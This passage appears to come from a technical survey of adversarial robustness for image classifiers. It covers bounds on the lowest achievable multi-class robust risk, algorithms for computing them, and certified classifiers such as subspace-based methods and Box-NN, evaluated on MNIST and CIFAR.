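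The upper bound comes from combining the best hard classifiers for each pair of classes. The combined classifier predicts the class chosen by all $K-1$ pairwise classifiers that involve it. At most one class can meet this condition, and if none does, the classifier can predict any label. A point of class $k$ is misclassified only if the adversary can make one of the $K-1$ pairwise classifiers involving $k$ err, so the error on class $k$ is at most the sum of its pairwise errors. The two errors for the pair $i,j$ add up to $2R^*_{ij}$. Summing over the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and dividing by $K$ gives the upper bound $(K-1)\bar R$.

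(If the classes have unequal shares, let $R^*_{ij}$ keep the relative shares of classes $i$ and $j$, and let $T$ be the sum of $(p_i+p_j)R^*_{ij}$ over all pairs. The same arguments give $T/(K-1)\le R^*_K\le T$.)

With ten classes and a mean pairwise risk of 1%, the ten-class risk is between 1% and 9%. Both extremes can occur:

- Suppose each class has nine small clusters, one for each other class, with 2% of its mass in each. Each cluster coincides with the matching cluster of the other class, and the remaining 82% of the class is far from everything else. Every pairwise risk is 1%. The adversary can cause errors on half of the 18% of the data in these clusters, so $R^*_K$ is 9%.
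- Suppose instead that 98% of each class is far from all the others, and the other 2% lies on one of the earlier black images with a single white pixel. At a Euclidean budget of 0.75, any two of these images conflict but no three do. A classifier that is right half the time on them has a robust risk of 1%.

With 1,000 classes, the upper bound of 999% is useless. A better bound comes from the optimal attack, which gathers the data into groups of differently labelled points. The groups can combine at most a fraction $2R^*_{ij}$ of class $i$ with points of class $j$, so an average data point shares its group with at most $2(K-1)\bar R$ others. In a group of $s$ points, a classifier is right about one in $s$. Since $1/s$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

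$$R^*_K\ \le\ 1-\frac{1}{1+2(K-1)\bar R}.$$

This bound, also derived here, is lower than $(K-1)\bar R$ once $(K-1)\bar R$ is above 1/2. For a mean pairwise risk of 1%:

| Classes | Lower bound | $(K-1)\bar R$ | Bound from group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 999% | 95% |

The range for 1,000 classes is almost as wide as the table suggests. Suppose the classes form 50 families of 20, where the classes within a family are identical and the families are far apart. Each class has a pairwise risk of 1/2 with 19 others and zero with the remaining 980, so the mean pairwise risk is 0.95%, yet $R^*_K$ is 95%. The white-pixel construction still gives a risk of 1% in images with at least 1,000 pixels. A low average pairwise risk is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for many classes.

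The lower bound can also be loose when every pair is hard. If all $K$ classes are identical, each pairwise risk is 1/2 and so is their mean, but $R^*_K=1-1/K$, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.999 for 1,000. The mean cannot exceed 1/2, because guessing between two labels is right half the time.

### A better combination of class pairs

A plain average can hide a few difficult pairs among many easy ones. Dai and colleagues improve it by weighting the pairs. For balanced classes, their bound is

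$$R^*_K\ \ge\ \max_s\ \frac1K\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}R^*_{ij},$$

where the weights $s_{ij}$ are nonnegative and symmetric, and each class's weights add up to 1. Equal weights give $\bar R$. Finding the best weights is an assignment problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

Suppose ten classes form five pairs, where the two classes in each pair are identical and the pairs are far apart. The plain average of the pairwise risks is only 5.6%. Putting all of each class's weight on its twin gives a bound of 50%, which is the true risk.

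Dai and colleagues interpret this bound as a game. The adversary learns the true class, picks a second class, and tells the classifier that the label is one of these two. The rule for picking the second class must be symmetric, so that the choice doesn't reveal which of the two is the true class. The adversary sees and perturbs the image only after this. The resulting risk is a lower bound on $R^*_K$ because the classifier has extra information.

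This adversary is weak because it must choose the second class before seeing the image. On MNIST at a Euclidean budget of 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher risks than all other pairs. Some nines may be close to a four and others to a seven, but this adversary cannot choose the second class to suit each nine.

### Capping the size of conflict groups

A stronger bound uses conflicts between individual points. Dai and colleagues take the full linear program for $R^*$ and keep only the constraints from groups of at most $m$ points. They call the result a truncated hypergraph. Removing constraints cannot lower the greatest achievable accuracy, so the resulting risk $R^*_{\le m}$ is a lower bound on $R^*_K$. This bound never decreases as $m$ grows and is exact at $m=K$.

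The capped program also describes a game with hints. The adversary sees the image and its label, then chooses the perturbed input and a list of $m$ candidate labels that includes the true one. The classifier sees the input and the list. Suppose three equally likely points of different classes share a reachable input. With $m=2$, the list always rules out one label, so the classifier can be right half the time and $R^*_{\le2}=1/2$. Without the list, it can be right only a third of the time, so $R^*_3=2/3$. With $m=1$, the list contains only the true label, so the risk is zero.

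A classifier that guesses among the $m$ labels on the list is right with probability $1/m$, so $R^*_{\le m}$ is at most $1-1/m$. For ten identical classes, $R^*_{\le m}$ is 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 for $m = 2$, 3 and 4, while the true value is 0.9.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound what a cap can lose. Take a group of $s>m$ points in an optimal attack, and replace it with all its subgroups of size $m$, equally weighted so that each point keeps its mass. The total weight of these subgroups is $s/m$ times that of the original group. A classifier can be right about one member of each group, so its accuracy on these points also rises by a factor of at most $s/m$. If $\Lambda_s$ is the total weight of the groups of size $s$ in an optimal attack, then

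$$R^*_K-R^*_{\le m}\ \le\ \sum_{s>m}\Bigl(\frac sm-1\Bigr)\Lambda_s.$$

For ten identical classes, the attack uses only one group size, with $\Lambda_{10}=0.1$. Capping groups at two classes therefore loses at most $4\times0.1=0.4$, exactly the difference between 0.9 and 0.5.

The same replacement leads to a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing the optimal attack. For each unit of weight, a group of $s$ points causes $s-1$ errors, and its subgroups cause $s-s/m$. Comparing these two numbers gives

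$$R^*_{\le m}\ \le\ R^*_K\ \le\ \frac{m(K-1)}{(m-1)K}\,R^*_{\le m}.$$

With ten classes, the factor on the right is 1.8 for a cap of two, 1.35 for three and 1.2 for four. For any number of classes, conflicts between pairs of points determine $R^*_K$ to within a factor of two. The average over pairs of classes was too low by a factor of 100 in the example with 50 families.

Capping group size at two often loosens the bound much less. The pairs-only program always has an optimal solution in which each robust accuracy is 0, 1/2 or 1. In such a solution, a larger group can violate its constraint only if it contains at least three points with the value 1/2, because a point with the value 1 forces all the points that conflict with it to 0. If no point has the value 1/2, the pairs-only bound is exact and a hard classifier attains it, however many larger groups exist.

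### An upper bound from random selection

An upper bound on $R^*$ requires a classifier. As shown earlier, for any set of points without conflicts between them, some hard classifier is robust on the whole set, but the largest such set is hard to find. Dai and colleagues therefore use a generalization of the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees a conflict-free set of at least a certain size.

Give each point $v$ a weight $w_v\ge0$. Draw points repeatedly, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and keep a point if it appears before every point that conflicts with it. Two conflicting points can never both be kept. Point $v$ survives with probability $w_v$ divided by the combined weight of $v$ and its conflicting neighbours. Some conflict-free set therefore has at least the average probability, so

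$$R^*_K\ \le\ 1-\sum_{v:\,w_v>0}p_v\,\frac{w_v}{w_v+\sum_{u\text{ conflicts with }v}w_u}.$$

The weights affect the upper bound considerably. In the earlier example with class 1 points at 0 and 3, class 2 points at 1.5 and 6, and a budget of 1, equal weights give a bound of 0.42. Giving zero weight to the point at 1.5 lowers the bound to 0.25, the true value.

Dai and colleagues use the robust accuracies from the pairs-only program as weights. Points with value 1 are then always kept, because their conflicting neighbours have weight 0. If a fraction $h$ of the data has value 1/2 and the rest has value 0 or 1, the upper bound exceeds $R^*_{\le2}$ by at most $h/2$.

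### Algorithms and their costs

All of these calculations need a test for whether several points share a reachable input. In Euclidean space, this means checking whether the smallest ball that contains the points has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$. Dai and colleagues calculate the radius of the sphere through the points from their distances alone. If $D$ is the matrix of squared distances, is invertible, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, then

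$$r^2=\frac{1}{2\,\mathbf 1^{T}D^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

For an equilateral triangle with side $s$, this gives $r=s/\sqrt3$, as before. If the sphere's centre lies outside the convex hull of the points, a smaller ball contains them and fewer points determine it.

García Trillos and colleagues build the list of conflict groups in stages. Every part of a conflict group is also a conflict group, so any conflict group of three must combine two known pairs that share a point. The algorithm merges such pairs and tests whether each result is a conflict group. It then builds groups of four from groups of three, and so on up to the cap.

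Their first algorithm solves the earlier dual program using only the groups on this list, with the weights at each data point summing to that point's probability. This gives the capped risk exactly, but the number of groups can grow like $n^m$ for $n$ points per class, and a general solver becomes slow long before the number of groups gets that large.

Their second algorithm adapts Sinkhorn's method from optimal transport. It adds an entropy term of strength $\eta$ to the program, which forces the weight of every conflict group $r$ into the form

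$$\pi(r)=\exp\Bigl(\frac{\sum_{v\in r}g_v-1}{\eta}\Bigr).$$

Each data point now has just one unknown, $g_v$, which plays the part of its robust accuracy. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For each class, compare the total weight of the groups at each point with that point's probability.
2. Choose the class with the largest mismatch.
3. Add $\eta\log(p_v/W_v)$ to $g_v$ for every point $v$ of that class, where $W_v$ is the total weight of the groups containing $v$. Since no group has two points of the same class, this corrects the whole class at once.

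When the total mismatch is small enough, a rounding step scales down excess weight and leaves missing mass unattacked. The result is a valid attack, so its risk is a lower bound on $R^*_K$. Coming within $\delta$ of the capped optimum takes on the order of $m^2K^2G\log(Kn)/\delta^2$ operations, where $G$ is the number of conflict groups up to the cap.

For ten classes of 100 points each and groups of at most three classes, García Trillos and colleagues give a worst-case complexity of order $100^9$ for linear programming and $100^3$ for the Sinkhorn method, ignoring logarithmic factors. A smaller $\eta$ makes the Sinkhorn method more accurate but slower, and values below about 0.01 cause numerical problems. On a synthetic problem with six classes, $\eta=0.1$ already came close to the exact value.

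*Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) avoids the cap with a different method. It starts from the fact that a linear program with $N$ equality constraints has an optimal solution with at most $N$ nonzero variables. Ten classes of 100 points can form more than $10^{20}$ groups, but some optimal attack uses at most 1,000 of them. This limit is the total number of points, regardless of how many classes they are divided into.

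The method searches for useful groups as follows:

1. Start with each point in a group by itself, which corresponds to no attack.
2. Solve the linear program using only the current groups.
3. Choose parents from the groups with positive weight. Change a parent by adding a point of another class, exchanging a point or removing one.
4. Add the new group if its points share a reachable input. After a fixed number of attempts, return to step 2.

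Every intermediate solution is a valid attack, so stopping at any time gives a lower bound on $R^*_K$. The bound never falls as the search continues, but it may stop improving before it reaches the optimum. Ordinary column generation would also use the current robust accuracies to choose groups, since a new group can improve the attack only if the accuracies of its points add up to more than 1. Penka uses such a test when the adversary incurs a penalty that grows with squared distance, but for a fixed budget the method adds every valid group it finds.

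Penka tested the method on ten heavily overlapping synthetic classes and on 30 classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. According to the paper, capping group size would considerably underestimate the risk in both cases. By the factor-of-two inequality, even a cap of two would give more than half the true risk.

### Lower bounds calculated from data

Dai and colleagues calculated exact three-class risks for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST, with a Euclidean adversary:

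| Budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| 3.5 | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| 4 | not calculated | 0.408 | 0.399 |

The training and test samples of equal size give similar results, and the full training set gives higher risks. Like the earlier two-class measurements, these values are exact only for the images used.

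In three-class problems on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, including groups of three raised the bound visibly only after the risk passed about 0.4. For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues used the full training sets and capped group size at two, three and four. The three bounds hardly differed at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, they found about 3 million conflict groups of three images and 10 million of four, but these did not change the bound. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

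The robust accuracies explain why so many groups had no effect. At small budgets, few images had the value 1/2 in the pairs-only solution. At larger budgets, a substantial fraction did, but few of these were in a conflict group of three such images.

The Caro–Wei upper bound was close to the lower bounds at small budgets, showing that leaving out larger groups of classes had little effect there. It rose sharply once the budget reached about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the true risk could lie anywhere in a wide range. The best weighting of class pairs gave a much weaker lower bound than the capped programs.

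The running times on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 show the cost of larger groups:

| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
| Conflicts between at most two images | 188 seconds |
| Conflicts among at most three images | 2.9 hours |
| Conflicts among at most four images | unfinished after 24 hours |
| Best weighting of class pairs, one pair at a time | 328 seconds |
| Caro–Wei upper bound | 192 seconds |

The paper describes weighting class pairs as the most efficient method, but in this table the pairs-only program is both faster and more accurate. Running the 45 two-class calculations in parallel would change the comparison.

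García Trillos and colleagues reached similar conclusions with smaller samples of 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and in CIFAR-10. For both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances, caps of two and three gave almost identical risks below 0.3. The Sinkhorn values were slightly lower than the exact ones, but the Sinkhorn method still worked at budgets where linear programming took too long.

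García Trillos and colleagues compared the caps with the full program on four classes of 50 images. In almost every plot, the pairs-only bound matched the full four-class value while the risk was below 0.3. Above that level the bounds began to differ, especially in $\ell_\infty$, where three differently labelled images conflict together whenever each pair of them conflicts. They consider this range less relevant because a risk of 0.2 already suggests that the training budget is too large.

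Results on low-dimensional data were less regular. The tests used 180 points from six Gaussian classes in the plane, 150 irises of three species and 214 glass samples of six types. The number of conflict groups rose abruptly at certain budgets, which slowed the calculations. The optimal attack sometimes used fewer large groups at a higher budget, because new pairings became available.

A synthetic test by Dai and colleagues shows at what adversarial budget groups of more than two classes start to matter. They drew 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane, with variance 0.05 and means at distance 3 from the centre of an equilateral triangle. The means are 5.2 apart, so the adversary can bring two of them together at a budget of 2.6 and all three at a budget of 3. Up to a budget of about 2.5, the better of two simple classifiers attained the minimum risk. One divides the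 plane into three equal sectors, and the other always gives the same label. Above 2.5, neither attained the minimum. The solution that used only pairs then gave most points a robust accuracy of about 1/2, and adding groups of three changed some of these values to about 1/3 or 2/3.

### The gap to trained networks

Dai and colleagues compared the calculated risks with those of networks trained by TRADES, a method that penalizes changes in a network's predictions under attack. For three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), the networks' robust risk on the training images was never much below 0.6, even at a budget where the minimum was near zero. A classifier that always gives the same label has a risk of 0.67. The gap between the networks' risk and the minimum was much larger than in earlier two-class experiments.

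With all ten classes, the networks' risk was also well above the Caro–Wei upper bound at small budgets. This is stronger evidence that the networks are suboptimal than a gap above a lower bound, because the upper bound guarantees that a better classifier exists for those images.

Networks with certificates, which are proofs that their predictions stay the same within the budget, also had high risks. On the leaderboard that Dai and colleagues consulted, the best certified network for MNIST as of 2023 had a risk of 0.27 when the budget was 1.52, and the lowest risk rose to 0.44 when the budget was 2. For CIFAR-10, the lowest certified risks were 0.6 and 0.8, for budgets of 1 and 2 respectively. The paper gives the lower bound as zero in all four cases. The zero for MNIST at a budget of 2 must be approximate, because the three-class risk of 0.0045 on the training images implies a ten-class risk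 of at least about 0.001.

Larger networks reduced the training risk on the three CIFAR-10 classes only at a budget of 1, the smallest tested. Dai and colleagues also tried removing the images that even the optimal classifier could not always classify robustly. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, removing them raised the network's risk over all the training images from 0.57 to 0.64.

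## Building a robust classifier when one exists

The existence theorem builds its classifier from sets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ that hold most of each class. In practice we have only a finite sample from each class, not the sets themselves. The simplest substitute is to give an input the label of the nearest training point. If the classes are a distance $G>2\varepsilon$ apart, this rule stays correct under perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ at any point that has a training point of its own class closer than $G-2\varepsilon$. But getting training points that close can take an enormous sample. For example, if a class fills a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, it takes at least $10^{10}$ training points to have one within 0.1 of every point.

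Knowing the shape of the classes can greatly reduce this number. For instance, any ten linearly independent points in a ten-dimensional linear subspace determine it. Pal and colleagues used such assumptions to build two classifiers, one for classes near linear subspaces and one for classes that fit into boxes.

### Classes near low-dimensional subspaces

The 2023 paper by Pal and colleagues assumes that each of $K$ equally common classes lies close to its own low-dimensional linear subspace. It also assumes that the training points $s_1,\dots,s_M$, with labels $y_1,\dots,y_M$, lie exactly on these subspaces and span them.

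To classify an input $x$, the method tries to write it as a combination of a few training points. Finding the combination with the fewest points is computationally hard, so the method minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients instead:

$$\min_{c,e}\ \sum_i|c_i|+\frac\lambda2\|e\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x=\sum_ic_is_i+e.$$

Here $e$ is the part of $x$ that the training points leave unexplained, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for it. The dual problem is

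$$\max_d\ x\cdot d-\frac1{2\lambda}\|d\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad|s_i\cdot d|\le1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Completing the square turns the objective into a constant minus $\|d-\lambda x\|^2/(2\lambda)$. The solution $d^*$ is therefore the point closest to $\lambda x$ in the polytope $Q$ of all $d$ that satisfy the constraints. A training point $s_i$ is active if $|s_i\cdot d^*|=1$, and only active points can have nonzero coefficients in the original problem. The classifier outputs the most common label among the active points.

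For example, suppose the training points are $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(0,1)$ with label 2, and $\lambda=2$. Then $Q$ is the square with corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$. Scaling the input $(0.9,0.3)$ by $\lambda$ gives $(1.8,0.6)$, and the closest point of the square is $(1,0.6)$. Only the first training point is active there, so the output is 1.

The same happens for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. An adversary can therefore increase the first coordinate of $(0.9,0.3)$ by any amount without changing the output. Increasing the second coordinate by 0.2 makes both training points active and produces a tie.

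### Why the output is constant on a polyhedron

For each active training point, let $t_i$ be $s_i$ or $-s_i$, with the sign chosen so that $t_i\cdot d^*=1$. Let $F$ be the set of points in $Q$ at which exactly the same constraints hold with equality as at $d^*$. The theorem states that the active set is the same for every input $x'$ of the form

$$\lambda x'=f+v,\qquad f\in F,\qquad v=\sum_{i\text{ active}}\alpha_it_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0.$$

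The proof shows that $f$ is the point of $Q$ closest to $\lambda x'$:

1. Every $z$ in $Q$ has $z\cdot t_i\le1$, while $f\cdot t_i=1$ for the active points. Therefore $(z-f)\cdot v=\sum_i\alpha_i(z\cdot t_i-1)\le0$.
2. It follows that $\|z-\lambda x'\|^2=\|z-f\|^2+\|v\|^2-2(z-f)\cdot v\ge\|z-f\|^2+\|v\|^2$.
3. The right-hand side is smallest when $z=f$, so $f$ is the closest point. Since $f$ lies in $F$, it has the same active training points as $d^*$.

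Any rule that depends only on the labels of the active points therefore gives the same output everywhere on this set of inputs, which is a polyhedron. This holds for any number of classes, even if the classes are not close to subspaces. The subspace assumption is a reason to expect the active points to have the right label.

The polyhedron certifies only one input, which is a weaker guarantee than robustness to the adversary the paper first describes. That adversary may move an input anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the union of the subspaces. Every linear subspace contains the origin, so the adversary could move all the data there, and every classifier would have a robust risk of at least $1-1/K$.

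### Comparison with randomized smoothing on MNIST

Pal and colleagues compared their classifier with randomized smoothing, a standard way to certify robustness. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and outputs the label that a base classifier gives most often. If that label has probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, the output stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the certified region is a ball around the input.

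The subspace classifier used 10,000 MNIST training images and $\lambda=2$, with every image scaled to length 1. It classified about 97% of test images correctly. The smoothed classifier, which used an ordinary convolutional network as its base, certified fewer than 10% of the images at budgets above about 0.06.

Certified accuracy can be low just because the certificate is weak, so the paper also reports an attack on the smoothed classifier that keeps each perturbed image inside the subspace classifier's polyhedron. The attack reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to below 10% at a budget of about 0.4. The subspace classifier kept its accuracy, because its output provably cannot change inside the polyhedron.

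This test favours the subspace classifier, since the attacks never leave the region where its output is constant. The smoothing certificate was also weaker than it could have been, because Pal and colleagues estimated $p$ from only 100 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.933, so the certified radius cannot exceed $1.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the limit would be $3.8\sigma$.

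Smoothing also certifies perturbations outside the polyhedron, because its certified ball can extend past a nearby face of the polyhedron, as a ball of radius 0.3 around $(0.9,0.3)$ would in the small example. The largest ball that fits inside the polyhedron would give the subspace classifier a Euclidean certificate too. But calculating that ball's radius exactly requires one constraint for each vertex of the face $F$, and in high dimensions there can be far too many. Pal and colleagues instead used an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs, and it found perturbations that change those outputs.

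They also smoothed the subspace classifier to obtain Euclidean certificates. The smoothed version is a different classifier, so the original polyhedral certificate does not automatically apply to it.

For CIFAR-10, the paper replaced the images with features from networks trained to match human judgments of similarity, and the results were much the same. Those certificates apply to bounded changes in the features. The paper leaves open whether a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features.

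### A constant output can be wrong

The theorem guarantees that the output does not change, but the output can still be wrong. The classifier mislabeled about 3% of the test images, and for those images the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong throughout the polyhedron. Robust accuracy on a test set therefore counts only images that the classifier both certifies and labels correctly.

Even when the original output is right, the true label may change within the polyhedron. Since every $\alpha_i$ can grow without limit, the polyhedron extends indefinitely in the direction of each active training image. Suppose the input is a 4 and its active images are mostly fours, with one nine. The polyhedron then contains images that are almost identical to that nine except in brightness, and the classifier labels them 4. Pal and colleagues report that the active images usually, but not always,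 show the same digit as the input. Some attacked images inside the polyhedra also looked ambiguous.

The method is also slow, taking 11.7 seconds per image on one processor. According to the paper, its main limitations are that it relies on a clean training set and on linear subspaces, while real images are noisy and may not lie near such subspaces.

### Boxes for attacks on a few pixels

The 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues applies the nearest-set rule to attacks that change a limited number of pixels. Its classifier, Box-NN, approximates each class by a union of axis-aligned boxes. Each box specifies an interval $[a_i,b_i]$ for every pixel $i$ and contains the images whose pixel values all lie in their intervals.

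The $\ell_0$ distance from an image $x$ to a box is the number of pixels outside their intervals, because each of those pixels has to change and setting each one to a value inside its interval is enough. Computing this distance takes one pass over the image, but it can be intractable for a set of arbitrary shape. Box-NN outputs the label of the nearest box.

Its certificate compares two distances. Let $d_1$ be the distance to the nearest box and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest box with any other label. Changing one pixel changes the distance to each box by at most 1. After $t$ changes, some box with the original label is within $d_1+t$, and every box with another label is at least $d_2-t$ away. The output therefore stays the same whenever

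$$t<\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}.$$

If an image is 3 pixels away from its nearest box and 30 away from the nearest box with another label, the output withstands any 13 changes, however large. The certificate holds for any number of classes and any set of boxes. (The formula printed for certified accuracy also counts $t=(d_2-d_1)/2$, where a tie is possible. This can overstate a radius by at most one pixel.)

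### Training the boxes

The aim of training is to have as many images as possible with a correct label and a large certificate. Counts of images and pixels jump from one whole number to the next, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use them directly. Pal and colleagues therefore change the objective in several ways:

- They maximize the average certificate over the training images, which combines all budgets into one objective. Misclassified images count negatively.
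- They replace the minimum over boxes with a weighted average that favours the nearest boxes. With an exact minimum, each image would adjust only a couple of boxes at a time.
- They cap each certificate at 50. Otherwise, for many images, a few boxes at very large distances dominate the objective, and the remaining boxes learn slowly.
- They replace the count of pixels outside their intervals with the total amount by which pixels lie outside.

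Training starts from boxes centred on randomly chosen training images, with each interval extending 0.1 on either side of the pixel's value. Because of the last change, training uses a different distance from the certificate. In the training distance, a large change to a single pixel counts more than a small one. The certificates reported for test images still use the exact count.

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

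The competing methods of 2020 to 2023 hide parts of an image from an ordinary classifier and combine the resulting votes. Levine and Feizi (2020) keep a random subset of pixels, set the rest to zero, and repeat this many times. If each copy keeps 45 of 784 pixels and the adversary changes 8, about 38% of the copies contain a changed pixel, so a label with more than 88% of the votes keeps its majority. Jia and colleagues (2022) derived a tighter certificate for the same procedure. Both certificates rely on random sampling, so they hold only with a chosen confidence level.

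Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the pixels into disjoint groups and take one vote from each group. One changed pixel can affect only one vote, so the output stays the same as long as the number of changed pixels is less than half the winning label's lead. Withstanding more changes requires more groups, which leaves fewer pixels in each group and makes the votes less accurate. A second version adds a run-off between the leading labels.

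The usual summary is the median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which the method certifies a correct label for at least half of the test images.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |
| Levine and Feizi | 8 | 16 |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 | not reported |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, majority vote | 9 | not reported |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, run-off | 12 | not reported |

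The table gives each competing method's best setting. Box-NN had the highest median on both datasets, although it beat the run-off method by only one pixel. Some competing methods certified more images when few pixels were changed, so Box-NN gives up some accuracy on lightly altered images in exchange for certificates that cover more changed pixels.

These are simple greyscale datasets, and Pal and colleagues found training harder on more complicated data. They argue that such data need the same geometry in principle, and they attribute the difficulty mostly to requiring that boxes be aligned with the axes, which makes distances easy to calculate but restricts the shape of the decision regions. They suggest using shapes that are easier to learn, even though distances would take longer to calculate.

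Another difficulty is that a box lets every pixel vary independently, while pixels in photographs vary together. Suppose the images of one class consist of ten regions, each with a single brightness between 0 and 1. In a second class, half of each region is brighter than the other half by 0.5. Any two images from different classes differ in at least half of their pixels, so a very robust classifier exists. But a box whose intervals are all at least 0.5 wide can contain images of both classes. Covering the first class with boxes narrower than 0.5 in every region takes at least $3^{10}$, or 59,049, boxes.

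### How many examples robust learning needs

Without such knowledge of the shapes, a learner has to find the class regions from examples, and robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of the result, robustness in $n$ dimensions takes on the order of $\sqrt n$ times as many samples as ordinary accuracy.

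A calculation for one simple learner shows where the factor comes from. Let classes 1 and 2 have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner negates the class 2 examples, averages all $N$ examples into a vector $w$, and classifies $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$.

A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy if $\sigma$ is somewhat below $n^{1/4}$, because the errors in the different coordinates of $w$ mostly cancel. They don't cancel under attack, because the adversary can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is about $n\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$ when noise dominates $w$. The average score without an attack is $n$, so robust accuracy requires $N$ to be at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. For $\sigma$ near $n^{1/4}$ and fixed $\varepsilon$, this is of order $\sqrt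 n$.

With $n=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, training on a single example gives an ordinary error below 0.01% but a robust risk above 99.9%. With ten examples, the robust risk falls to about 0.5%. The lowest possible robust risk for these classes is about $10^{-23}$, so the high robust risk with one example is due entirely to a failure to learn a robust classifier.

Dan and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to other pairs of Gaussian classes and other norms. Their lower bound on the excess robust risk, the amount by which a learner's robust risk exceeds $R^*$, is of order $R^*n/N$. This bound vanishes as $R^*$ approaches zero, so it cannot explain why a robust classifier might be hard to learn when the classes are perfectly separated.

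The earlier lower bound of order $n/N$ by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for two classes that some linear classifier separates robustly, does cover that case. It holds under any $\ell_p$ distance with $p>1$ and for any fixed limit above 20 on the aspect ratio. The aspect ratio is the diameter of the data divided by the margin, which is the Euclidean distance from the best linear boundary to the nearest data. A fixed limit on this ratio keeps the ordinary error at order $1/N$.

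In one dimension, let class 1 be uniform on $[-1,-\varepsilon]$ and class 2 uniform on $[\varepsilon,1]$. Only the threshold 0 has zero robust risk. A learner given $N$ examples that puts the threshold midway between the two closest examples of different classes is off by about $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ on average, which gives a robust risk of about $1/(2N)$. Its ordinary error is zero once the threshold is within $\varepsilon$ of 0. In $n$ dimensions, a linear boundary can also tilt in $n-1$ directions, and the learner has to determine the tilt in each from examples near the edge of a class.

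For wider gaps, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm for linear classification. Their version learns boundaries through the origin. For each training point, it finds the perturbation that moves the point furthest toward the wrong side of the boundary defined by the current weight vector $w$. If the perturbed point $z$ gets the wrong label, the algorithm adds $yz$ to $w$, where $y=\pm1$ is the true label.

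The usual perceptron argument limits the number of updates. Suppose a unit vector $u$ satisfies $u\cdot yz\ge g$ for every perturbed point $z$ with label $y$, and every such point has norm at most $B$. Each update raises $u\cdot w$ by at least $g$ and raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $B^2$, because $w\cdot yz\le0$ when $w$ misclassifies $z$. After $m$ updates, $mg\le\|w\|\le B\sqrt m$, so $m\le B^2/g^2$. If we stop at a random point in the training sequence of $N$ examples, the chance that an attack on the next example succeeds is at most $B^2/(g^2N)$, which does not involve the dimension.

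Both theorems concern two classes. For $K$ equally common classes, we can train one such classifier for each pair, using about $2N/K$ examples, and combine them as in the earlier pairwise upper bound. If every pair has the extra margin $g$, the expected robust risk of the combination is at most of order $K^2B^2/(g^2N)$. We derived this extension ourselves, and the factor $K^2$ may be larger than necessary.

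For deep networks, theorists often bound the gap between training and test performance by the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Adversarial attacks can increase this complexity, and earlier bounds on the increase grew with the network's depth and width. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound that depends on neither. A separate worst-case bound in the paper shrinks only like $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the input dimension. For $n=784$ and $N=60{,}000$, that factor is still 0.986.

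### How large the network must be

A robust classifier can also be too complex for any network of practical size. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li et al., 2022) studies two separated classes and networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A network with $nN$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can be robust on $N$ training points. But for some separated classes, low robust risk on new data requires a network whose size is exponential in $n$, even though a linear classifier makes no errors on unperturbed data. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, a size exponential in $k is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

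A counting argument shows how this can happen. As shown earlier, the unit ball in 784 dimensions can hold about $10^{512}$ points that are all more than 0.2 apart. We can choose such points in 783 dimensions, where more than $10^{511}$ fit, and label each by a coin toss. We then add a coordinate with a tiny positive value for label 1 and a tiny negative value for label 2.

The sign of the last coordinate gives the label, so a linear classifier makes no errors when there is no adversary. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to recover the labels, which were set by coin tosses, from the other 783 coordinates. The nearest-point rule does this with zero robust risk, but it has to store every point.

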